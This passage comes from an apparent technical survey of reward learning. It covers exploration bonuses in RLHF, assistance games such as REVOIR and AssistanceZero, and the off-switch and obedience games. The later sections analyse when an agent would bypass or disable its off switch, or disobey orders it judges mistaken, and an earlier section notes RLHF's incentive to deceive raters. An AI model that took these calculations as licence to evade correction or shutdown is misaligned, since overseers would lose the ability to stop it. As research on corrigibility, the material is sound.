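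XPO and SELM avoid this by drawing one response from the reference model, but a poor reference model can make that comparison useless too. In Li and Yan's second example, the reference model nearly always produces a response with zero reward, while the two other responses have rewards of $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max} - 2$. If $r_{\max}$ is 10, both good responses beat the bad one more than 99.9 percent of the time, so it is almost impossible to learn from these comparisons which is better. If the two good responses were compared directly, the better one would win 88 percent of the time. Qi and colleagues' method, which compares each new policy with a fixed baseline, could have the same problem.

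The delay in this second example can grow exponentially with $r_{\max}$ when the reference model is poor enough. XPO's guarantee avoids the exponential dependence on $1/\beta$ in VPO's guarantee, but XPO can still be delayed in this way.

### Li and Yan's remedy

Li and Yan fix this by comparing a response from the previous policy with one from the current policy, and by using the latest policy for calibration. In the first example, a policy that favors $a_1$ and $a_2$ becomes the standard for comparison. The untested $a_0$ looks promising relative to that policy, so the next policy tries $a_0$, and the human compares it with $a_1$ or $a_2$. In the second example, the policies soon stop producing the bad response, so the human compares the two good ones.

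After $T$ rounds, the regret of this method is at most of order

$$T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)},$$

multiplied by factors that grow only polynomially with the number of responses and the range of rewards. The exponent is 0.5 when $\beta = 0$, 0.52 when $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.67 when $\beta = 1$. VPO and XPO have guarantees of order $\sqrt{T}$, which is slightly better for large $T$, but with factors that can be exponentially large. Li and Yan conjecture that avoiding those factors requires a slower rate.

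The new bound also includes a factor of $\kappa^\beta$, where $\kappa$ measures how badly the reference model can underrate responses that humans prefer. For $\kappa = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is only about 2. The proof covers a bandit with a limited set of responses and no prompts, so it does not yet provide a useful guarantee for a language model, which can write an enormous number of responses.

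### Newer exploration bonuses

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, find a different fault in optimistic methods. They prove that the basic optimistic term, without calibration, has no effect on the policy under the usual KL penalty. Under several other penalties, it pulls the policy toward responses the reference model already produces often. VPO, XPO and SELM avoid this in practice by changing the basic formula. Li and colleagues propose a general bonus, GEB, that includes these versions as special cases and favors responses that are unlikely under the reference model.

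They trained two language models for three rounds with each method. A reward model supplied the preferences and judged how often each trained model beat its original version:

| Method | Mistral-Instruct, win rate (percent) | Llama-3-8B, win rate (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, no bonus | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| SELM | 77.6 | 74.2 |
| XPO | 79.7 | 72.4 |
| VPO | 78.6 | 71.6 |
| GEB, three versions | 79.7 to 81.0 | 74.3 to 75.0 |

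None of the three earlier methods beat plain DPO on both models. GEB did, but only by one to three points. It helped more on hard mathematics, where Li and colleagues trained only on problems that the reference model had failed to solve in two attempts. Given 16 attempts at each problem, models trained with DPO solved 58 percent of OlympiadBench, while those trained with GEB solved between 65 and 66 percent. A program checked the answers, so the gain came from finding correct solutions rather than from learning what people prefer.

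GEB's bonus is closer to state-novelty exploration than to exploration over reward hypotheses, because it treats a response as uncertain when the reference model rarely writes it, even if earlier comparisons have determined its reward.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) bases the bonus on past comparisons instead. Its method, DEPO, computes the bonus from the difference between the two responses' features, using nearly the same formula as the last-layer Laplace approximation for reward uncertainty. The bonus is therefore largest for pairs that differ in ways past comparisons have not covered.

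After three rounds with Llama-3-8B, DEPO's win rate on prompts like those in training was 74.1 percent, compared with 72.9 for XPO and 72.5 for DPO. It solved 18.8 percent of programming problems of medium difficulty, where test results determined the preferences, compared with 15.2 for XPO and 14.5 for DPO. The method's regret bound still contains a factor that grows exponentially with the scale of the reward.

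Zhang and colleagues also found that drawing both responses from the current policy gave a higher final reward than drawing one from the previous policy and one from the reference model. This fits Li and Yan's second example, in which comparisons with a weak reference model are too easy. DEPO worked well with both responses drawn from the current policy, which also suggests that the trap in their first example may be less common in practice.

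The gains from these bonuses can't be compared directly with the tenfold saving with Gemma, though they look small beside it, because the experiments measured different things. Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues gave every method the same three rounds of training, while Asghari and colleagues counted how many comparisons each method needed and updated their model after every 64. Asghari and colleagues also tried training without a separate reward model, as DPO does, and could not make it competitive with their online method.

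### Curiosity about text

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) rewards a language model for writing novel text. RLHF tends to make a model's responses more alike, which is a drawback for tasks such as writing stories. The novelty bonus, adapted from the prediction-error bonus of Pathak and colleagues, is the error in predicting the language model's internal features after the next token. The model receives the bonus only when it picks a token other than the most likely one, which happens about 20 percent of the time.

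Sun and colleagues tested four models with one to seven billion parameters. On average across four measures of diversity, the bonus made summaries 6 to 18 percent more diverse than ordinary RLHF did, and responses to instructions 7 to 14 percent more diverse. Scores from the reward model stayed about the same or rose slightly. On MT-Bench, a set of questions outside the training data that GPT-4 graded, all four models scored higher with the bonus. However, their responses were generally still less diverse than before RLHF. Giving the bonus for every token lowered the quality of summaries without making them more diverse than the selective version did.

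Curiosity makes responses more varied, but in this method it does not help the agent learn what people want, because the reward model is fixed before the curiosity bonus is introduced and no human compares the novel responses. If the reward model overrates some unusual kind of response, curiosity may help the policy find it, and no new feedback will correct the mistake. The bonus can also reward a change of wording that makes no difference to the human. For example, a model that usually answers "Positive." could earn the bonus for writing "Positive sentiment.", but Asghari and colleagues' agent ranked that pair as the least useful to ask about.

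## Deciding whether to ask, act or wait for correction

In RLHF, the developer decides when a human gives feedback and what form it takes, and the agent at most chooses which responses to show. An assistant told to clean up a shared folder has more options. It can ask the user which files to keep, delete the ones that look useless, or move a few and see whether the user objects. Assistance games treat all of these as actions in a single game, where anything the human does may be evidence about reward.

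### The assistance game

An assistance game has two players, a human and an assistant, who share one reward function that only the human knows. Fern and colleagues introduced the idea in 2014, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed it in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The game consists of:

- a set of states, and a set of actions for each player, $\mathcal{A}^H$ and $\mathcal{A}^R$;
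- a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, which depends on both players' actions;
- a set $\Theta$ of reward hypotheses, with a reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ for each hypothesis $\theta$;
- a distribution $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ over starting states and hypotheses, and a discount factor $\gamma$.

The true $\theta$ comes from $P_0$ at the start, and only the human sees it. Both players then try to maximize the same expected return:

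$$J(\pi^H, \pi^R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big].$$

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that assistance games remove an incentive for deception found in RLHF, where an assistant can gain by fooling the human into giving a good rating. In an assistance game, the assistant's return depends on the true reward, whatever the human believes.

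The best policy for each player depends on the other's policy, which makes the game hard to solve. Researchers usually simplify it by fixing a model of the human, $\pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$. Shah, Freire and colleagues (2020), in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, showed that the assistant then faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is a Markov decision process with a state the agent cannot fully see. The hidden part here is $\theta$. The assistant keeps a belief $b$, its posterior over reward hypotheses, and uses Bayes' rule to update it to a new belief $b'$ after every human action. The highest return it can expect from state $s$ with belief $b$ is

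$$V(s,b) = \max_{a^R} \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta) + \gamma V(s',b')\big],$$

where the average is over hypotheses, human actions and next states. A question is just an action that leads the human to answer. The equation contains no bonus for information. Information is valuable because a better belief $b'$ leads to better actions later. To solve the equation exactly, the assistant would have to plan for every belief it might come to hold, which is feasible only in small games.

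### One policy for learning and acting

Many reward-learning methods learn the reward in one stage and act on it in a later one. Shah and colleagues compared this arrangement with a single policy that does both. Suppose a robot has to make soup for a human who is equally likely to want tomato or lentil and will be home in an hour. The right soup earns a reward of 10, the wrong one earns 0, and each hour until dinner subtracts 1. Both soups take an hour of chopping the same vegetables and then an hour of cooking.

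| Plan | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Chop, guess, cook | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Wait, ask, chop, cook | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Chop, ask, cook | 10 − 2 = 8 |

A robot with a single policy for learning and acting can choose the last plan, unlike one that has to finish learning before it acts. It can start with the chopping, which is useful under both hypotheses, and leave the choice of soup until the human can answer.

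The robot also has to plan for what it will learn. Each soup is worth 5 on average, so if the robot treats this average as final, it expects the last plan to earn no more than the first. An essay on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment and mathematics, attributes this mistake to counting only past observations. If the robot evaluates each plan using everything it will have observed by the end, it gives the last plan its full value of 8.

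The same calculation keeps the robot from asking irrelevant questions. If it finds no lentils in the kitchen, it has no reason to ask which soup the human wants. A robot that asked all its questions before looking in the cupboard might ask about dozens of soups it could not make.

The human's ordinary actions can also replace a question. Suppose the human puts tomatoes on the counter. The probability of this is 0.8 if the human wants tomato soup and 0.1 otherwise. The robot's belief in tomato soup rises from 0.5 to 0.89, and the value of asking falls from 5 to 1.1. If a question subtracts 2 from the reward, the robot should now start cooking without asking.

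### REVOIR

The things a user might mean in a conversation are too many to list, so a language model cannot solve the game exactly. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, approximate the solution with a method called REVOIR, which looks one question ahead. In robotics, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, had already used expected value to decide both which comparison a robot should ask for and when to ask. REVOIR works as follows:

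1. A language model writes several hypotheses about the user's intent, typically five or six. It rates how well each one fits the conversation, and the ratings become weights $w_n$ that sum to one.
2. The model drafts an answer $a$ and rates how well it would serve each hypothesis, from 0 to 1. The value of acting is the weighted average of these ratings minus the cost of reading the answer:
$$V^{\text{act}}(b) = \sum_n w_n\, G(a, \theta_n) - C(a).$$
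3. The model writes five possible questions. For each question $q$, it plays the user under each hypothesis and writes a reply $y_n$. It then updates the weights, drafts a new answer and rates that:
$$V^{\text{ask}}(q) = \sum_n w_n \big[V^{\text{act}}(b'_n) - C(y_n)\big] - C(q).$$
4. If the best question has a higher value than acting, REVOIR asks it and returns to step 1 with the user's real reply. Otherwise it gives its answer.

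The user sets the penalties as word budgets. A message within the budget has no penalty, and the penalty then rises to 1 at twice the budget.

One test question is who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several remakes. Suppose REVOIR gives a weight of 0.6 to the 1947 original, 0.3 to the 1994 remake and 0.1 to a television version. An answer that names only the 1947 actor has a value of 0.6. If REVOIR first asks which version the user means, its answer has a value of 1. The question is therefore worth asking if the penalty for asking is less than 0.4.

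Now suppose the user certainly means the 1947 film but might be settling a bet or writing a quiz. Asking why they want to know could provide one bit of information about their intent, but the right answer to give them would be the same either way. An agent that seeks information gain would still ask if asking were little enough trouble.

### When a correction is cheaper than a question

The value of asking also depends on what happens after a wrong answer. If the user can correct the assistant, acting is itself a way of getting information. REVOIR estimates the probability of a correction as one minus the weight of its leading hypothesis, which is 0.4 in the film example. If a correction costs $c$ and leads to the right answer, acting at once is worth

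$$0.6 + 0.4(1 - c) = 1 - 0.4c.$$

Asking first is worth 1 minus the penalty for the question. If a question and a correction each carry a penalty of 0.1, acting is worth 0.96 and asking 0.90, because asking always incurs the penalty, while acting incurs it only when the guess is wrong. Acting is worth less when the assistant is about to delete files, since no correction will bring them back. With a penalty of $c = 1$ for a wrong guess, acting is worth only 0.6.

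Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions, each with several valid interpretations. The language model GPT-4o-mini played the user and graded the final answers from 0 to 1. The table shows results for the small model Llama-3.1-8B, with the two cost-aware methods at their largest word budgets. "Clarifications" counts both questions and corrections.

| Method | Questions, no corrections possible | Correctness | Clarifications, corrections possible | Correctness |
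|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| ReAct (written reasoning between actions) | 3.8 | 0.54 | 5.1 | 0.57 |
| Ask until nearly certain | 3.9 | 0.52 | 11.9 | 0.54 |
| Information gain minus cost | 9.1 | 0.54 | 10.2 | 0.56 |
| REVOIR | 5.6 | 0.55 | 3.9 | 0.56 |

When corrections became possible, REVOIR's total fell while every other interactive method's rose. The differences in correctness are small, even considering that a model that paraphrased the reference answer scored only 0.62. The main reason to use REVOIR with this model is therefore that it seldom bothers the user, but without corrections ReAct did almost as well with fewer questions.

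With a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, ReAct asked very few questions and its answers were clearly worse than REVOIR's. With reasoning effort set above low, the model asked hardly any. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that it spent the extra reasoning on composing an answer instead of considering whether to ask.

An assistant can also avoid asking by covering every interpretation. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered the Santa question with a list of actors from several versions. When the model used more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than all the interactive methods, because the grader did not penalize length. A user who wanted one name might have preferred a short question.

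All the users in these experiments were simulated. Nine people checked some of the conversations, and their judgment of whether an answer would satisfy the user matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases. REVOIR also kept its advantage when the simulated user dismissed a fifth of its requests for clarification. But because it looks only one question ahead, it can fail to ask two questions that are useful only together.

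### Preferences in the kitchen

The other test, ADAPT, has the assistant make breakfast for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. It takes place in a text simulation of a household with more than 230 objects. The score is the percentage of the user's preferences that the result satisfies. REVOIR asks all its questions before it starts work, while the competing methods can also ask questions while they work.

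| Method | Score, familiar users | Score, new users | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 27.5 | 28.6 | 0 |
| Reflection-DPO (fine-tuned to ask) | 44.1 | 42.9 | 10 |
| Always ask | 52.1 | 50.8 | 22 |
| REVOIR, no examples, whole lists | 35.0 | 33.0 | 2 |
| REVOIR, no examples, separate preferences | 51.5 | 49.5 | 2 |
| REVOIR, with examples, separate preferences | 58.8 | 56.0 | 2 |
| Assistant that knows the preferences | 65.5 | 65.5 | 0 |

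The best version of REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of preferences, compared with about 44 percent for the fine-tuned policy, and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. The result for new users is the fairer comparison, because for familiar users the examples in REVOIR's prompt included the true preferences of the people it was serving.

Much of the gain seems to come from how REVOIR represents its beliefs. One version treats each hypothesis as a complete list of preferences, while the other keeps a separate probability for each preference, so an answer about milk can change the assistant's belief about milk without affecting the rest. This change alone raised the score for new users from 33.0 to 49.5 percent when the prompt contained no examples. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did not test other rules for asking with the same beliefs on ADAPT, so the experiment does not show how much the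 value-of-information rule contributed. The assistant that always asked did worse than the best version of REVOIR despite asking 11 times as many questions. This also suggests that using the answers well mattered more than collecting them.

### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues studied a game in which the human and the assistant both work and neither can send messages, unlike REVOIR, where users talk but leave the work to the assistant. In their Minecraft Building Assistance Game, the two build a house in a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the human can see the plan, so the assistant has to work it out from what the human builds and breaks. The game has more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20.

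Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1, and each incorrect one loses 1. If the assistant thinks a block belongs somewhere with probability $p$, placing it there earns $2p - 1$ on average. It should therefore wait for more evidence when $p$ is below one half, and build when it is confident. Digging out a foundation takes much less knowledge of the plan than adding decorations.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error without a model of the environment. The assistant had to learn to predict the house and act on its predictions at the same time, using a reward that also depended on the human's moves. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could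 be dangerous because the assistant might keep the human from acting so that it could do the work itself.

Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, which learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero knows the rules and the goal of its game, but an assistant does not know what the human wants or will do next. AssistanceZero's network therefore has four outputs:

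- how promising each of the assistant's actions is;
- how much reward to expect from here on;
- the probability of each type of block at each place in the finished house;
- the probability of each possible next action by the human.

During the search, the assistant simulates taking an action, samples a human action from the network's predictions, and estimates the reward by averaging over possible houses. The network then makes new predictions from the simulated history, so the search accounts for what the assistant would learn. After each batch of games, training moves the first output toward the search's choices and the other three toward what happened in the games.

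The table shows results with a simulated human on houses the assistants had not seen in training:

| Assistant | House completed (percent) | Human's building actions | Built by the assistant (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6 | 203 | 0.0 |
| PPO, best of many variants | 74.1 | 191 | 7.2 |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8 | 158 | 27.0 |

AssistanceZero did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off the search after training, so its advantage does not come from extra computation during play.

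### Which model of the human

An assistant trained with a poor model of the human may not help real people. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models with recordings of five people building houses. Models that maximized reward built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. Models that imitated the recordings predicted people's actions well but built too slowly, probably because small mistakes accumulated. piKL, which combines imitation with search, predicted actions nearly as well and completed 91 percent of a house in 20 minutes, compared with 95 percent for people. Assistants trained with piKL did best across the simulated humans, and those trained with the reward-maximizing models did worst. Methods that assume people act nearly optimally, including many in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, may have the same problem.

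Laidlaw and colleagues then used a piKL human to compare AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation. One predicted the human's next action, much as code completion does. The other started from that predictor and learned to copy an expert human assistant, which corresponds to the supervised fine-tuning that precedes RLHF. The two imitation assistants each saved the human about five of 245 actions, while AssistanceZero saved 66.

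They also ran a study with 16 people. After a practice round, each participant built the same house four more times in varying order: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. Participants rated helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the fine-tuned assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0. Participants also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and they particularly liked how AssistanceZero handled corrections. In one case, it made the walls too high, the human broke one of the extra blocks, and it removed the rest.

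Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, so their experiment does not show that assistance games produce better assistants than RLHF. Such a comparison is difficult because a person would find it hard to judge a single action, such as a step to the left, in isolation, and because RLHF usually treats the assistant as the only agent in the environment.

Fixing a model of the human also leaves out how people adapt to an assistant. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study repeated games in which the assistant sees only the human's actions. They give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for this setting, and measure regret against the best pair of policies the two players could have used.

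### The inference ceiling

A person who knows that an assistant is watching may act differently to show what they want. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) use a game about building blocks to show that an assistant that ignores this can become impossible to correct, at least for one step.

A human and a robot have stacked one block on another, and each will add one more, with the human going first. The human wants one of two shapes. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each incorrect block loses 1:

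| Human's block, robot's block | Reward if the human wants wide | Reward if the human wants tall |
|---|---|---|
| Side, side | 2 | 0 |
| Side, top | 0 | 2 |
| Top, side | 0 | 2 |
| Top, top | −2 | 0 |

Suppose the robot assumes that the human acts as if alone. Someone building the wide shape alone would have to put the next block at the side. Someone building the tall shape could put it in either place, and would choose the side half the time. If the robot's prior probability for the wide shape is $b$, its posterior after seeing a block at the side is

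$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

Assuming more rationality cannot raise this inference ceiling, because the formula already assumes a perfectly rational human. The same problem arises whenever an action is optimal under more than one hypothesis.

With a prior of 0.2, the ceiling is 0.33. Adding a second block at the side then has an expected reward of 0.67, compared with 1.33 for adding one on top, so the robot completes the tall shape. If the human instead starts with a block on top, the robot rules out the wide shape and adds a block at the side, which also completes the tall shape. A human who wants the wide shape therefore cannot get it, and this is true whenever the prior for the wide shape is below one third.

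Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot incorrigible in the short term. It misinterprets the only action from which it could have learned what the human wants, but it does not resist the human. Resistance is the worry in the off-switch game, where a robot can choose whether to let a human switch it off.

### Reading actions as signals

The remedy is for the robot to treat the human's action as a deliberate signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac derive the meaning of each signal in stages. They start with a literal robot, which interprets actions as above but sometimes picks the action with the lower expected reward. They then consider a human who anticipates how this robot will respond. With a prior of 0.2 and a rationality of 1 for the literal robot, it follows a block at the side with another at the side 34 percent of the time, and a block on top with another on top 12 percent of the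 time. The human's expected rewards are then:

| Human's block | If the human wants wide | If the human wants tall |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

A rational human who wants the wide shape will start at the side, and one who wants the tall shape will start on top. The final, pragmatic robot expects this, so when it sees a block at the side, its belief in the wide shape approaches certainty as the human's rationality increases, whatever its prior. It then adds a second block at the side, for a reward of 2, the same as if it had known the goal from the start.

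This result requires a game that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call action-separable. Each goal must have best signals that are not best for any other goal, and sending a signal must not reduce the reward. They prove that one round of this reasoning then gives the best possible strategies for the whole game, and their algorithm quickly checks whether a game meets the conditions. Many games will not. The Minecraft game, for example, has about 20,000 actions and more than $10^{400}$ goals, so most goals cannot have a signal of their own. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave games with shared signals to future work.

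The human also has to be rational enough to act on the differences in the table. If the human's rationality is 5, a block at the side raises the pragmatic robot's belief in the wide shape from 0.2 to 0.71, but if the human's rationality is 1, the belief rises only to 0.31 and the robot still builds the tall shape. The differences shrink as the imagined literal robot becomes more rational. When the literal robot's rationality is 10, a human who wants the wide shape gains only 0.0025 by starting at the side. If the literal robot never made mistakes, the human would have no reason to prefer either starting block for either goal.

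### If the human is not signaling

Other alignment researchers have objected that a pragmatic robot depends more heavily on its model of the human, because it may see signals where the human intended none. The block game shows what this could cost. Suppose one human in five wants the wide shape, which matches the robot's prior. The average rewards are:

| Robot | Human acts as if alone | Human signals |
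|---|---|---|
| Literal | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic | 1.2 | 2.0 |

A human who wants the tall shape but acts as if alone will start at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot will then build the wrong shape. In this example, the pragmatic robot does better than the literal robot only if more than half of humans signal which shape they want.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives the human more control even if its model is wrong, because it responds more strongly to what the human does. They tested this with calculations on the block game, not with people, so the tests do not show how often real users would send the expected signals. But a person who gets the wrong shape from the pragmatic robot can start with a block on top next time and get the tall one. With the literal robot and a prior below one third, a person who wants the wide shape cannot get it with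 either starting block.

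## Why uncertainty about reward can make an agent defer

Unlike the robot in the block-building game, a more capable agent might be able to disable its own off switch. Almost any goal gives it a reason to, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that uncertainty about reward can give an agent a reason not to disable the switch.

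### The off-switch game

The agent is considering one action, which has reward $U$ for the human. The human knows $U$, while the agent has only a posterior over it. The agent moves first and has three options:

- act at once, which bypasses the human and earns $U$;
- switch itself off, which earns 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that the human either allows it, for a reward of $U$, or presses the off switch, for a reward of 0.

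Proposing and waiting is deference. If $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows an action with reward $U$, deferring is worth $\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]$. The incentive to defer is the difference between this and the better of the other two options:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}.$$

A perfectly rational human allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative, so

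$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\} \;\ge\; 0.$$

This is the value of information from the first section, applied to learning whether $U$ is positive. Free information cannot make the best choice worse on average, so the agent never loses by deferring. It strictly gains if it thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative.

In the first section's worked example, action A earns 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the alternative is shutdown instead of action B, acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the incentive to defer is 4. Even an agent that is 99 percent sure the action is good should defer to this human, although it gains only 0.1.

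The agent has an incentive to defer because the human's decision depends on $U$. If a faulty switch turned the agent off 40 percent of the time regardless of what it was about to do, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, less than the 2 it would expect from acting at once. An agent that believes the human switches it off at random therefore has no reason to keep the switch working.

### When the human makes mistakes

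Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring on action A is then worth

$$0.6 \times (1-e) \times 10 - 0.4 \times e \times 10 = 6 - 10e.$$

This falls to 2, the value of acting at once, when the human is wrong 40 percent of the time. More generally, if the agent gives hypothesis 1 a probability of $p$, deferring is worth $10(p - e)$ and acting is worth $10(2p - 1)$. For $p$ of at least one half, the agent defers only while

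$$p \le 1 - e.$$

In other words, the agent defers unless it is more confident that the action is good than that the human will judge correctly. If the human is right 90 percent of the time, an agent that is 85 percent sure the action is good will ask, and one that is 95 percent sure will act without asking. An agent that is certain will bypass any human who ever makes a mistake. The rule is symmetric for $p$ below one half, where the agent switches itself off without asking if $p$ is below $e$.

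An agent is sometimes right to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

The simple threshold holds because the possible gain and loss are both 10. With a gain of $g$ and a loss of $l$, the agent prefers deferring to acting when

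$$(1-p)(1-e)\,l \ge p\,e\,g.$$

The left side is the expected harm that the human prevents, and the right side is the expected benefit that the human blocks by mistake. Suppose an agent is 99 percent sure that its action is good, and the human is wrong 5 percent of the time. If the possible gain and loss are both 10, the left side is 0.095 and the right side is 0.495, so the agent acts. If the loss were 1,000 instead, the left side would be 9.5 and the agent would defer. An agent that takes rare disasters seriously can therefore defer to a human who is less reliable than it is.

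Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the calculation to any belief about $U$. They treat a human who errs as a rational player who, with some probability, wants the opposite outcome. The agent's choice then depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average reward of good actions, the average reward of bad ones, and the human's reliability in each case. Deferring beats acting when

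$$P(U<0)\; k^-\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0] \;\ge\; P(U \ge 0)\,(1-k^+)\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid U \ge 0],$$

where $k^+$ and $k^-$ are the probabilities that the human judges a good and a bad action correctly. (The published condition contains a misprint, and this version follows from its proof.)

The result is exact only if the human's mistakes are unrelated to how much is at stake, although Wängberg and colleagues present it as covering any kind of human error. Suppose that a good action is equally likely to be worth 1 or 9, and that the human wrongly stops 40 percent of those worth 1 and none of those worth 9. The human allows 80 percent of good actions, and the average reward of all good actions is 5, so the formula gives deferring on a good action a value of 4. The true value is 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 4.8. An agent using the five numbers would therefore defer too rarely to someone who gets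 the important decisions right.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, people do make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. A human with rationality 1 wrongly stops an action worth 1 about 27 percent of the time, but an action worth 10 only about once in 22,000 times. For human errors that depend on the stakes in any such way, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the incentive when the agent's belief about $U$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

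$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\, P(\text{correction}).$$

In a correction, the human overrules the agent's best guess. The second term is the loss that corrections would cause if they were independent of $U$. The first term is the benefit from their dependence on $U$, and it grows with the agent's uncertainty and with $\pi'$, the rate at which the human's probability of allowing the action rises with the reward.

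The table shows the incentive for an agent that expects a reward of 1 on average. The fallible human judges $U$ with a Gaussian error of standard deviation 1 and allows the action if $U$ seems positive.

| Standard deviation of the agent's belief | Incentive with a perfect human | Incentive with a fallible human |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.004 | −0.13 |
| 1 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

If asking doesn't reduce utility, the agent always defers to a perfectly rational human, but when it is fairly sure of itself, its incentive to defer is so small that a slight loss from asking would cancel it. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that if asking reduces utility, an agent with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational human.

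Making an agent more uncertain than its evidence warrants can make it defer, but can also reduce the reward it earns. Suppose an action is good with probability 0.9 and the human is wrong 20 percent of the time. Acting has an expected reward of 8 and deferring 7. If a designer makes the agent believe the probability is only 0.6, it will defer, and the expected reward will fall by 1. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the average reward was highest when the agent's uncertainty matched its evidence. Adding uncertainty reduced the reward more when the agent had more actions to choose from, because an agent that ignores what it knows also makes worse proposals.

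### What obedience costs

In the off-switch game, the human only approves or rejects the agent's proposal. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a human who gives orders. The human knows the reward function but sometimes makes mistakes, and orders an action at each step. The robot infers the reward function from all the orders so far, then decides whether to follow the latest one. Milli and colleagues define the autonomy advantage as this robot's reward minus that of a robot that follows every order.

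If the robot's model of the human is correct, choosing the best action under its posterior never does worse on average than following every order. Following every order is optimal only if the human always orders the best action. In simulations with 10 possible actions and 10 features, the robot gained more in the long run from disobeying a less rational human, though it took longer to learn what that human wanted. As the robot learned, it obeyed less, and in the limit it follows an order only when the order is right.

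These results assume a correct model, so Milli and colleagues also examined incorrect ones. The robot might, for example, misjudge the human's rationality. Suppose it assigns probability 0.8 to option A being better than option B by 1 and 0.2 to the reverse, and the human orders B. If the robot assumes a rationality of 1, its probability for A falls to 0.60 and it disobeys. If it assumes a rationality of 2, the probability falls to 0.35 and it obeys. A robot that ignores its prior and uses the maximum likelihood estimate, the reward function that best explains the orders, picks B in both cases.

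Milli and colleagues prove that a wrong assumption about how rational the human is never changes what a maximum likelihood robot does in their model. Such a robot also follows the first order it receives whenever some reward function would make that order optimal, if it limits the size of the reward weights. No other robot that acts on an estimate of the reward is more obedient to the first order. The maximum likelihood estimate, though supposedly worse, may therefore be safer for a designer who does not trust the prior or the model of human error.

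Errors in the robot's model of what the human could care about do more damage. Suppose a robot describes three actions by two features, with values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weighting of these features makes the middle action the single best one. If the human orders the middle action because of something the robot does not represent, such as how noisy each action is, the robot treats the order as a mistake. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and could earn less reward than a robot that followed every order. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary at first but still did better than a fully obedient robot.

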